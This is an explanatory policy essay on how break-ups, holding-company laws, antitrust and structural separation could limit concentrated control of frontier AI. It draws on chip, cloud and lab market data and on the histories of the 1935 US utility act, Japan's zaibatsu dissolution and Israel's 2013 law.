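# Limiting Concentrated Control of Frontier AI by Law: Break-ups, Separation, Antitrust and Licensing

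## Who controls frontier AI, and in what sense control is concentrated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the firms that train them. Building and running these models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres. A few firms, nearly all of them American, own most of that compute and train the strongest models. Many proposals for AI borrow from the laws that legislatures and courts made to deal with concentrated private power in railways, oil, electricity, banking and telephones. Some of those laws broke companies up, while others kept lines of business apart, blocked mergers, made firms serve their rivals or required a licence. Which of them would help depends on what is concentrated in AI, and at which point in the supply chain.

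### Chips, cloud, models, applications

The AI supply chain has four layers. At the bottom, companies design chips. Cloud providers buy the chips, install them in their own data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train models. At the top, firms, often the developers themselves, build applications such as chatbots and coding assistants.

Nvidia leads the chip layer. It accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google, which designs its own processors (TPUs), had 25.4%. Nvidia depends on Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures most of its processors and also supplies its rivals, and on South Korea's SK Hynix, its main source of the fast memory that AI chips need.

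Nvidia's dominance is declining. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan found that its share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers had dropped to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. Analysts at the Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES expect Nvidia to ship 33.1% of AI accelerators in 2027, with Google close behind, as UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026) reports. That forecast counts chips rather than computing power, so it is not directly comparable with the 62.5%.

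Most chips go to very large buyers. Nvidia's top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. The biggest owners are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. By Epoch AI's count, the five in the United States (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million "H100-equivalents", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). One H100-equivalent matches the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 processor. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the others: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.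 Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, although that estimate leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

The fleets are growing fast. The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier (Chen 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*).

Some companies, such as Meta, own compute but have no cloud division to rent it out. Amazon had 26% of cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Over the year, Amazon's share fell three points and Google's rose three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). AI-specific services make up only about a third of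 the cloud infrastructure market, so these shares are a rough guide to who rents out AI compute.

Five developers lead the model layer in compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that their compute use in December 2025 ranged from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind could have been using anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

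OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the newer cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and SpaceXAI, are also its direct rivals.

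Outside these five, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba publish strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The application layer has far more firms, but the same large companies own many of the routes to users. Jack Corrigan's *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* (2025) lists mobile devices, online marketplaces, software packages and web browsers as such routes.

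### Market power, control and a lead in capability

People use the word "concentration" for three conditions that do not always occur together. Market power is a seller's ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing its business. Control is concentrated when few people or bodies decide how to use compute and frontier models, whatever the prices or the number of sellers. A developer has a lead in capability when its models can do things no other developer's models can.

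In a simplified, hypothetical AI industry, five labs compete fiercely, but all rent computing power from the same three cloud providers, and every chip comes from one designer.

Market power in frontier AI is mostly at the bottom of the supply chain. If one lab doubles its prices, customers move to another, perhaps within days. Cloud providers have more power to raise prices, because a lab that wants to leave must find a comparable cluster elsewhere and move its work there. The chip designer has the most power, because it can raise prices across the whole industry and, in a shortage, choose which cloud gets chips first. An antitrust authority would probably start with the chip designer and leave the labs alone.

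Nine firms hold most of the control over frontier AI. The executives and directors of five labs decide which models to train, what behaviour to train into them, whom to serve and what to withhold. Three cloud providers could cut off a lab's computing power if their contracts allow it, and one chip designer could cut off a cloud provider's supply of chips. Competition limits some of the labs' choices, since customers will leave a lab whose model refuses too many reasonable requests. But it gives outsiders almost no say over whether a lab should start a dangerous training run, and it may push all five labs to go ahead because none wants to be the one that waits. Having ten labs instead of five would lower prices a little, but nearly everyone would have no more say in these decisions than before.

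A company can also have a monopoly without having sole control. An electric utility may be the only seller in its city, but have little freedom because a public commission sets its rates and the law requires it to serve anyone who asks. The utility then shares control with the commission.

A lab can lead in capability without having any market share. A model it keeps for its own use has no sales, but may be the strongest AI in the world, and the lab may be using it to speed up its own research. In the imagined industry, where five labs are about equally capable, no lab holds such a lead for long.

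Measured leads in the AI industry are short. Open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier models by about four months since January 2026 on a capability index described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States is about six and a half months ahead of China (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). A gap of a few months has little effect on prices. Its effect on control depends on how much a developer can do with a better model in that time, which changes as models take over more research work.

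The layers of the industry also overlap. Google works in all four: it designs chips, owns more compute than anyone, rents some of it to Anthropic and trains models that compete with Anthropic's. Cloud firms have also taken stakes in labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud firms depend on the labs too. The bank Jefferies estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together brought in about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 25% of Azure's (Microsoft's cloud) and 6% of Amazon's, according to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026). With nearly half its cloud revenue coming from two customers, Google is likely to hesitate before cutting off either. This gives the two labs bargaining power, but it doesn't increase the number of people who make the decisions.

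### Measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000 divided by *n*. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. For example, one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

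If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which is 2*ab*. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that adds more than 100 points in such a market is presumptively illegal.

Epoch's estimates of compute use can stand in for market shares at the model layer. The result is illustrative, because compute use does not measure sales and the calculation treats five developers as the whole market.

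| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 807 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 666 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 376 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 266 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 100 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | about 2,200 |

That is well above the 1,800 threshold, and about the same as for a market of four or five equal firms. Even a merger of the two smallest, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, would add 2 × 16.3 × 10.0, or 326 points. The uncertainty about DeepMind has little effect on the index, which stays between about 2,200 and 2,450 at either end of Epoch's range for it.

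The choice of market matters far more. Epoch estimates that the world had around 16 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five labs used well under half of it, and the rest went to recommender systems, smaller developers, image generation and the like. As shares of that total, the five labs contribute only about 325 points. A firm that wanted to merge would argue for this wider market, and a regulator would argue for the narrower one.

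For the compute layer, Synergy's shares of cloud revenue are real market shares. The three leaders contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293 points. Oracle and Alibaba (4% each) together add 32, SpaceX (3%) adds 9, CoreWeave and Anthropic (2% each) together add 8, and a dozen firms with about 1% each add 12. The total is roughly 1,350, which is only moderate concentration. Measuring ownership of AI chips instead of cloud revenue gives a similar result, and the five hyperscalers contribute about 1,240 points.

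So the layer with the "ferocious" rivalry scores higher on concentration than the cloud layer it depends on. Chips score far higher than both, since Nvidia's and Google's shares of shipped computing power alone contribute about 4,550 (3,906 + 645).

The index takes one market at a time and treats every firm in it as independent, which is a serious limitation in AI. It doesn't reflect that Google appears in all three calculations, as a developer, a cloud provider and a chip designer, or that Anthropic rents computing capacity from Google. The index is therefore a reasonable first indicator of market power but a poor indicator of control.

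### Ferocious competition, few hands

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law. At a forum in Aspen on 19 August 2026, he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to the near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw the danger upstream, where existing monopolies in chips, energy or construction might squeeze the developers that depend on them, or a company might buy its way to a chokepoint. When pressed on whether four or five major labs are enough, he declined to name a number. He said the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling, which he took as a good sign however many developers remain.

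This holds up fairly well as an account of market power. The chip figures and the pace of releases support him. But his list of worries, at least as Broadband Breakfast gives it, oddly omits cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent compute to the independent labs and run their own AI labs, so they have the means and a reason to squeeze rivals.

His point about falling costs applies to matching last year's best model, but not to staying at the frontier. Matching that model gets cheaper every year, so newcomers can afford to follow closely, and open-weight developers stay only a few months behind. Staying at the frontier gets more expensive, and very few developers can afford it. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million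 in all of 2023.

The number of leaders may shrink, too. Epoch AI estimated in May that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that both were growing faster than the world's stock. As a naive illustration, suppose their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year. After *t* years it is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which passes 40% within two and a half years and 80% within five. Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the available compute by 2028. Both projections assume that money, power and chips keep arriving at the present rate, and Epoch doubts that they can for long. But even if growth slows, nothing in these figures suggests that the number of frontier developers is about to increase.

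Ferguson's optimism can be challenged even without consolidation, because market power is different from control. Even if five rivals release a model every week, those five companies still decide what to build, what safeguards to attach and whom to refuse. The Aspen speech can reassure someone worried about high prices, but it does not address the worry that a few unelected people will decide how the most powerful technology of the age develops. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue for an antimonopoly approach to AI, also look well beyond prices.

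### Why restrain control, and why keep scale

People who want to restrain the leading firms have several motives, and each concerns a different kind of concentration. The classic complaints about market power are high prices and the exclusion of rivals. Another common concern is innovation. Corrigan, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that dominant firms make an industry less inventive. He cites DeepSeek, which developed more efficient techniques because US export controls had limited its resources, and suggests that a less consolidated American industry might have found them first. His claim is hard to test, and the incumbents' rapid releases count somewhat against it.

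Corrigan's political argument seems stronger. Rich incumbents can more easily shape, block or fight the rules governments write for them, whether or not they overcharge anyone.

The gravest worry is that a small group could use AI to seize power. Would-be autocrats have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. A group that controlled AI able to do those jobs, and far stronger than anyone else's, would need much less cooperation. The danger comes from concentrated control combined with a lead in capability, and market shares are almost useless for measuring it.

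There are also serious arguments for keeping AI firms large. Frontier models are very expensive to develop. Epoch projects that the hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026, and small firms cannot raise such sums. Many in Washington also see large American firms as the country's advantage over China. The Institute for Progress estimates that a roughly sixteenfold US advantage in training compute would be worth a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese labs recover around half of it by training on the outputs of American models. A break-up would not necessarily forfeit the lead, because the chips would stay in the country, but it might prevent any single developer from using as many of them in one training run. There is also a safety argument for having few developers, since a government can monitor five labs more easily than fifty, and five can more easily agree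 to stop.

Several legal tools address different kinds of concentration. Holding-company laws restrict or dissolve companies whose main business is owning controlling shares in other companies. Structural separation is a general rule that bars firms in one line of business from owning or running another; for example, it might bar cloud providers from training frontier models. Antitrust suits let a court punish the abuse of market power with a conduct remedy, which changes how a firm must behave, or a structural remedy, which changes who owns what and may include divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of part of the firm. Merger control lets authorities stop a purchase before it concentrates a market further. An access duty requires a firm to serve rivals and customers on equal terms. Licences make an activity unlawful without official permission, and a charter is a licence for the firm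 itself, with terms for its ownership, governance and business. Both move some control from the firm to the government that issues them. An antitrust exemption lets competitors make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid, such as a joint promise to slow down.

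## Laws that dissolved holding companies

Holding companies that own other holding companies form a pyramid, in which a small investment at the top controls large assets at the bottom. The United States broke up the pyramids in its electricity and gas industry after 1935, the American occupation authorities did the same to Japan's industrial empires after 1945, and Israel passed a law against pyramids in 2013. All three targeted control as well as prices in particular markets, so they are the closest precedents for a law against concentrated control of AI.

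### How a pyramid multiplies control

If a power company has $1 billion of share capital and one vote per share, a holding company can control it for about $500 million by buying just over half the shares, which is enough to appoint the board. The holding company raises that money by selling its own shares, so a second holding company can control it for about $250 million, also raised from the public, and so on. With four holding companies stacked above the power company, the person at the top controls all five companies for a little over $31 million, or about 3% of the power company's capital. Outside shareholders have supplied the other 97% but cannot outvote that person at any tier.

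A controller who holds a fraction *s* of the shares at each of *n* tiers has paid for *s*^*n* of the bottom company's capital. With five tiers, that is 3.1% for a holding of exactly half at each tier and 3.5% for a holding of 51%.

Bonds and non-voting shares further reduce the money needed to control a company. If they supply half of its capital, voting shares supply the other half, so a controller needs a quarter of the total instead of half.

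| Tiers | Capital needed if all of it is voting shares | Capital needed if half of it is bonds or non-voting shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Promoters often kept control with less than half of the votes, since thousands of small shareholders rarely vote together. In 1931, people controlled five whole utility systems by holding common stock worth less than 1% of the systems' assets, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. Railways had pyramids too. *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010) quotes a 1932 estimate that the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railways, with assets of over $2 billion, through an investment of less than $20 million.

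A controller who owns about 3% of a company has a motive to take money out of it. Suppose a power company overpays by $1 million for engineering work from a firm that its controller owns outright. The controller gains $1 million and loses about $31,000 as a shareholder. Overcharging of this kind happened on a large scale. In a seven-year investigation of the utilities, the Federal Trade Commission found holding companies that made profits of 50% to over 300% of cost on services to their own subsidiaries. Regulators set electricity rates to cover a utility's costs, so customers could end up paying for the overcharges.

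Debt also makes a pyramid fragile. Suppose each company in the chain funds itself half with bonds at 5% interest and half with shares, and pays out all its profit. If the power company earns 6% on its assets, its shares return 7%, and those of the next three companies up return 9%, 13% and 21%. If it earns only 4.5%, the four returns fall to 4%, 3%, 1% and minus 3%, so the fourth company cannot pay its interest out of income. The SEC's staff blamed excessive debt for most of the 53 bankruptcies among utility holding companies between 1929 and 1936.

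### The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

By 1932, 13 groups controlled three quarters of America's privately owned utility industry, and the three largest held about 45%, according to *The Force Of The Public Utility Holding Company Act* (1977), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. State commissions regulated the local power companies but had little authority over their parent companies. Lesser (1940), in a lecture defending the Act, cited a case in which a state commission could not subpoena an out-of-state parent's records to examine its dealings with its local subsidiaries.

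Congress passed the Act during the Depression, against fierce opposition from the industry, and put the SEC in charge of it. The Act's declared policy was, with stated exceptions, to "provide as soon as practicable for the elimination of public-utility holding companies".

The Act began with registration. It presumed that a company with 10% or more of the votes in an electric or gas utility was a holding company, unless the company could show the SEC that it had no controlling influence. Lesser explained that registration was nominally voluntary. But an unregistered holding company committed a crime if it or its subsidiaries sold power across state lines, used the mails to sell securities or negotiate service contracts, or did any other interstate business. Exemptions went mainly to groups that operated largely within one state, on the theory that the state could regulate them alone.

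Registered companies then came under permanent supervision. They needed the SEC's approval to issue securities or buy utility assets. They could not borrow from their own utilities, and their service companies had to work for those utilities at cost.

Section 11 broke up holding companies, and their executives called it the "death sentence". It required the SEC to confine each registered group to a "single integrated public-utility system". For electricity, this meant plants and lines that were physically connected, or could be, and that could run economically as one coordinated system in a single area or region. The area or region could cross state borders, but it could not be so large that it impaired local management, efficient operation or effective regulation. A group could keep an additional system only if it was fairly small, lay close to the main one and could not stand alone without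 losing substantial economies. The group could keep other businesses only if they were "reasonably incidental, or economically necessary or appropriate" to running the utility.

A companion clause required the SEC to remove needless corporate complexity and unfair distributions of voting power within the group. According to *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020), a comparison of reforms in four countries, the Act allowed pyramids of no more than two tiers. As Burns explained to the American Bar Association in *Simplification of Holding Company Systems* (1938), the official term "simplification" covered removing intermediate holding companies, redistributing votes, and reorganizing the country's utilities into mostly separate local systems.

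Section 11 let a holding company submit its own simplification plan, which the SEC could approve and ask a court to enforce. If a company defied an order, the court could appoint a trustee, dispose of assets and reorganise the group (U.S. Code, 1996).

### From the first lawsuits to repeal

Fifty-seven smaller utilities registered, while more than a hundred companies sued almost at once in 13 federal courts, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. The SEC picked Electric Bond and Share, the country's second-largest utility group, with operations in 31 states, as its test case. It asked the courts to rule only on registration, the mildest part of the Act, and delayed in the hope that a hostile Supreme Court justice would retire. Two such justices had left by March 1938, when the Court upheld registration with one dissent.

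The holding companies then registered, and the SEC invited them to file voluntary plans. *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2014) quotes the SEC as saying that the plans sought to "justify the retention of existing scattered holdings". In 1940, nearly five years after the Act passed, the SEC gave up waiting and opened formal proceedings against the largest groups.

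One holding company, the North American Company, challenged the "death sentence" provision in the Supreme Court. It headed a group of about 80 companies with a capitalised value of more than $2.3 billion. They did business in 17 states and the District of Columbia, and supplied electricity to more than three million customers. The group also owned a coal mine and ran railways, warehouses and amusement parks. The SEC had ordered North American to keep one utility system and dispose of everything else.

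The holding company North American argued that it was only a large investor and left its subsidiaries to their local managers. In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the Supreme Court agreed that the company seldom intervened, but did not think this showed a lack of control. North American had often chosen the managers or had old ties to them, so they already agreed with it and it did not need to give them orders. It also dominated the subsidiaries' financing. The Court held that Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to make such a company sell its shares in subsidiaries.

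Later that year, in *American Power & Light v. SEC*, the Supreme Court also upheld the simplification clause. It accepted that "inequitable distributions of voting power" were an evil that Congress could remove. That reasoning matters for AI firms because several have unequal voting rights but no pyramid of holding companies.

The SEC had largely finished breaking up the utility holding companies by 1952, 17 years after Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act. At the peak in the 1940s, 234 staff worked on it. Holding companies controlled 86% of operating electric utilities in 1935 and 40.8% in 1955, according to Pérez-González. The share of utilities with more than two layers of owners above them fell from 64% to 2.3%.

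Some of this happened without forced sales. Bank and Cheffins describe how Electric Bond and Share cut nearly all its stakes to below 5%, another of the Act's thresholds, and how Central Maine Power absorbed its subsidiaries to stop being a holding company. Both changes produced simpler corporate structures, but Central Maine's managers ran the same plants before and after.

Enforcement faded once the big cases were over. By the end of 1976 the SEC regulated only 14 of slightly more than a hundred utility holding-company systems and had exempted the rest. Some exempt groups had gone into farming, trucking, real estate and data processing, and the GAO complained that the Act was meant to prevent this kind of sprawl. In the early 1980s the SEC asked Congress to repeal the Act, arguing that it had achieved its purposes. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to the Congressional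 Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*. The repeal removed the limits on geography and outside businesses, but federal and state utility regulators kept access to holding companies' books.

After the break-up, many more separate owners ran the electricity industry, and state commissions could regulate most of them. Each household still had only one power company after 1952, as it had before 1935. The Act spread out control but left market power for the commissions to deal with. This suggests that a law can address concentrated control without proof that prices are too high.

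### Did investors and customers gain?

Two studies of the Act support opposite conclusions. *The Public Utility Pyramids* (Mahoney 2012) examines share prices around the key events in Congress. Shares in the top holding companies and in their subsidiaries fell when the bill became more likely to pass and rose when it became less likely. If parents were mainly looting their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen when the bill became more likely to pass. Mahoney concludes that the subsidiaries' outside shareholders benefited from having a controlling owner.

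Pérez-González measured what happened to the companies afterwards, using production and financial records of 291 utilities from 1937 to 1960. He based his comparison on distance because holding companies might have sold their worst businesses, so simply comparing independent utilities with the rest would be misleading. The Act forced groups to give up utilities far from their main system, whether or not those utilities were doing well. Utilities in groups with 75% of their firms more than 500 miles from the parent were three times as likely to become independent as those in groups with 25% that far away.

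Utilities that became independent for this reason were more productive, lost less energy, earned more and paid higher dividends. Their prices were no higher, and among utilities whose parents had fought the Act in court, prices fell. The draft is preliminary, and distance is an imperfect instrument, since remote utilities may have served places that were growing faster anyway. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the industry's prediction that the Act would destroy it.

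Both studies could be right. Share prices in 1935 reflected what investors feared, and investors had no experience of such a law. Investors could also have lost while customers gained, if part of a utility's value came from overcharging. Their losses would then be no argument against the Act. But Mahoney's finding weakens the claim that the Act rescued minority shareholders, which was one of the main reasons Congress gave for it.

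Historians also disagree about how much of the decline in business groups the Act explains. Hamdani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kandel and others, which found that business groups of all kinds controlled 55% of America's non-financial corporate assets in 1932 and 9% in 1950. Most of those groups were not in utilities, so the Act cannot have been the only cause. Hamdani and colleagues also credit a tax on dividends between companies, which hit tall pyramids hardest because it applied at every tier, and the Investment Company Act of 1940, which limited how far investment companies could interfere in the firms they owned.

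Bank and Cheffins think pyramids were already rare outside utilities and the tax was too small to matter. In 1936 companies paid 15% tax on 15% of the dividends they received, an effective rate of 2.25%. Passing a dividend up through four companies would have cost about 9% of it, which was probably too little to make owners break up their groups. Rates had risen substantially by the early 1940s, so the tax may have mattered more by then. Neither side doubts that the Act ended the pyramids in utilities.

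### Japan and Israel

Before the Second World War, family-controlled pyramids called zaibatsu, such as Mitsui, held more than a quarter of Japan's capital assets and a much larger share of its heavy industry. The American occupation authorities partly blamed the zaibatsu for Japanese militarism and set up a Holding Company Liquidation Commission. The commission took shares from the holding companies and the families, and dissolved the major holding companies by decree. A new law banned holding companies, and the ban lasted fifty years. The authorities also removed the prewar managers.

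Japan's dissolution program was far larger than America's. The commission and a few other agencies received shares amounting to over 40% of all corporate assets in Japan, according to Hamdani and colleagues. The commission sold more than half of them to employees and to people who lived near the factories, often at low fixed prices. When the work was finished in 1950, individuals owned about 70% of all shares.

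That ownership pattern did not last. The occupation had left the big banks nearly untouched, partly because its leaders had come to fear communism more than monopoly. As individuals sold their shares, the banks and other companies bought them, often in firms from their own prewar group. By the mid-1950s individuals' share of ownership was back to its prewar level, and the keiretsu, networks of companies that held one another's shares, had replaced the pyramids. The families never regained control, but much of the influence went to the largest remaining institutions rather than to the millions of small owners the reformers had wanted.

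Israel's law followed a protest movement over the cost of living and some alarming defaults by large borrowers, rather than a war or depression. Around 2007, some thirty business groups controlled about three quarters of the value of the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange, excluding companies also listed abroad. The Law for Promotion of Competition and Reduction of Concentration, passed in 2013, limited corporate pyramids to three levels by 2017 and two by the end of 2019. It also made groups choose between owning large financial businesses and large non-financial ones, and required officials to consider a group's power across the whole economy when they applied antitrust policy or sold state assets. Regulators restricted lending to the groups at the same time.

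The number of groups fell from 34 in 2008 to 13 in 2019, and their share of the stock market's value fell from over 70% in 2010 to about 30%. Hamdani and colleagues warn against crediting the law with all of this. Some of the decline happened before 2013, and much of it came from groups that had borrowed too much and lost their companies to creditors.

Families also found a way to comply without giving up control, because the limit on levels counted only companies with publicly traded shares or debt. Of the 37 listed companies that the law directly affected, 21 merged with another company in the group or left the stock exchange after the controlling owner bought out the other shareholders. This cost the owners money and protected the minority shareholders, who got paid, but the same families still ran the same businesses.

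South Korea took a gentler approach after its financial crisis of 1997–98. It required half of the directors of large companies to be independent, improved disclosure and made it easier for shareholders to sue, but it did not try to dismantle the family groups known as chaebol, and it lifted a ban on holding companies. Between 2001 and 2017 South Korea's GDP grew by about 170% in nominal terms, while Samsung's assets grew by 570%. Much of Samsung's growth reflects Samsung Electronics' success in world markets, and later presidents were reluctant to confront the groups. Still, Hamdani and colleagues tentatively conjecture, from a comparison of only four countries, that rules on corporate governance could not substitute for rules on ownership.

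### Control structures inside AI firms

Most leading AI firms are not pyramids. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of Google DeepMind, and Meta's laboratory is part of Meta. Alphabet is formally a holding company, but there are no outside shareholders between it and DeepMind, so there is no leverage to remove. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have one class of ordinary shares and no majority owner. A limit on tiers copied from the American or Israeli law would leave almost all of these companies unchanged.

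Some firms separate control from ownership without tiers, most commonly through super-voting shares. If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own a fraction *x* of the stock have a majority of the votes when 10*x* > 1 − *x*, or when *x* is more than 1/11 (9.1%). This gives them about as much leverage in a single company as a pyramid of three or four tiers would. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half the votes at Alphabet with far less than half of its stock.

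The 1935 ban on unfair voting power, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1946, applied only to registered holding companies and their subsidiaries. A similar ban would cover these founders if Congress extended it to ordinary operating companies. With one vote per share, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would drop from 61% to about 13%, and the other shareholders could dismiss him. That would be a gain for anyone who fears that one person could use AI to seize power, but it would not create another lab or give the public a say. The new board would answer to investors, who may well want faster releases than the founder did.

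Limits on tiers also do not apply when one person leads two companies and neither company controls the other. Elon Musk, for example, controls SpaceX, which includes SpaceXAI, and runs Tesla. In 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, which he also controlled. An Israeli family could have merged its companies in the same way to comply with the 2013 law.

OpenAI's structure comes closest to those that these laws targeted. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under a 10% test like the one in the 1935 Act, the foundation would have to register as a holding company. It would pass a two-tier limit, because it has only one company beneath it.

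Dissolving the foundation would be a bad way to spread control, because its power over the board would pass to the other shareholders. Microsoft was the largest of these after the restructuring, with about 27%. Japan's reformers made a similar mistake when they removed the families but left the banks in place. There is a better case for keeping the non-profit parent and making it answer to the public for how it uses its votes.

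As Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the board, but they have no financial interest in the company. This is the most extreme possible form of the control that pyramids give over other people's capital, because the trustees have invested none of their own. The trust would therefore fail a rule that compared votes with investment before any founder did. It would probably also meet the 1935 Act's test of "controlling influence", however many shares it held.

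Yet the trust does not fit the abuse that Congress had in mind. The utility promoters used their votes to take money from other people's companies, and trustees with no stake in the business have much less reason to do so. The objection to the trust is instead that a few people whom nobody outside the company elected could decide what a leading AI developer does. That objection is stronger now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. It priced its initial public offering at $83 a share in November 2026, according to a Financial Times headline listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Legislators who wanted to restrain founders but keep trusts like this one would have to write an exemption and explain why founders could not set up friendly trusts of their own.

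Time would be a problem for any such statute. Utilities changed slowly, so the SEC could spend 17 years on them. Even the Israeli law, which faced no major court battle, gave companies six years to reduce their ownership structures to two levels. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept outgrowing everyone else for that long, the firms created by the process might matter less than those that had grown up in the meantime.

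Two parts of these laws do apply to power inside a single firm. A rule like Israel's on economy-wide concentration could make American officials weigh a company's position in chips, cloud and models together before they approved a merger or awarded a contract, but it would not take anything away from a company that simply grew. The "single integrated system" test could force such a company to give up businesses. If Congress replaced "one region" with "one layer of the AI supply chain", Google would have to choose between its chips, its cloud and its models. But power stations in different states already belonged to separate companies, and the SEC needed only to sell or distribute their shares. Google's laboratory shares chips, software and money with the rest of the company, so someone would first have to separate it. Such a law would regulate which businesses one owner may combine, and would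 have little to do with holding companies.

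## Structural separation: keeping infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it under different owners

Structural separation keeps the owner of infrastructure out of the businesses that depend on it. A railway that also mines coal has a reason to give its own mines the best service and leave other mines waiting for wagons. A government could order the railway to treat all mines alike and then check that it does. Under a separation rule, someone else must own the mines, so the railway has nothing to gain from favouring them.

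### Grades of separation

The Italian network company FiberCop lists several degrees to which lawmakers can separate two businesses. The mildest is separate accounts, where the firm keeps distinct books so that a regulator can see whether one business is covering the other's losses. With separate management, each business also has its own managers and incentives, and sometimes a board with outside members. Legal separation puts each business in its own company under a common parent. With separate ownership, the two companies have no significant owner in common, and neither may enter the other's market.

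The grade of separation changes the incentives of the railway manager who allocates wagons. With separate accounts, she still works for a company that earns more when its own mines do well. With separate management, her bonus may depend on the railway alone, but the parent company can replace her. Separate ownership is the only grade in which nobody above her profits from the mines.

Experts use the terms differently. Jamison (2013), writing about American experience, uses "structural separation" for separate subsidiaries under one parent and "ownership separation" for the strictest form. In most AI proposals, "structural separation" means separate owners.

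Separation also differs from a divestiture, which is a single event. A company that has sold its mines could buy new ones a year later, so Jamison counts both the sale and a ban on re-entry as parts of ownership separation. The settlement that broke up AT&T also barred the new local telephone companies from most long-distance service. A court normally orders a divestiture against one firm in a case about that firm's conduct, while a separation statute covers every firm in the trade, including those founded later, with no need to prove that any of them did wrong.

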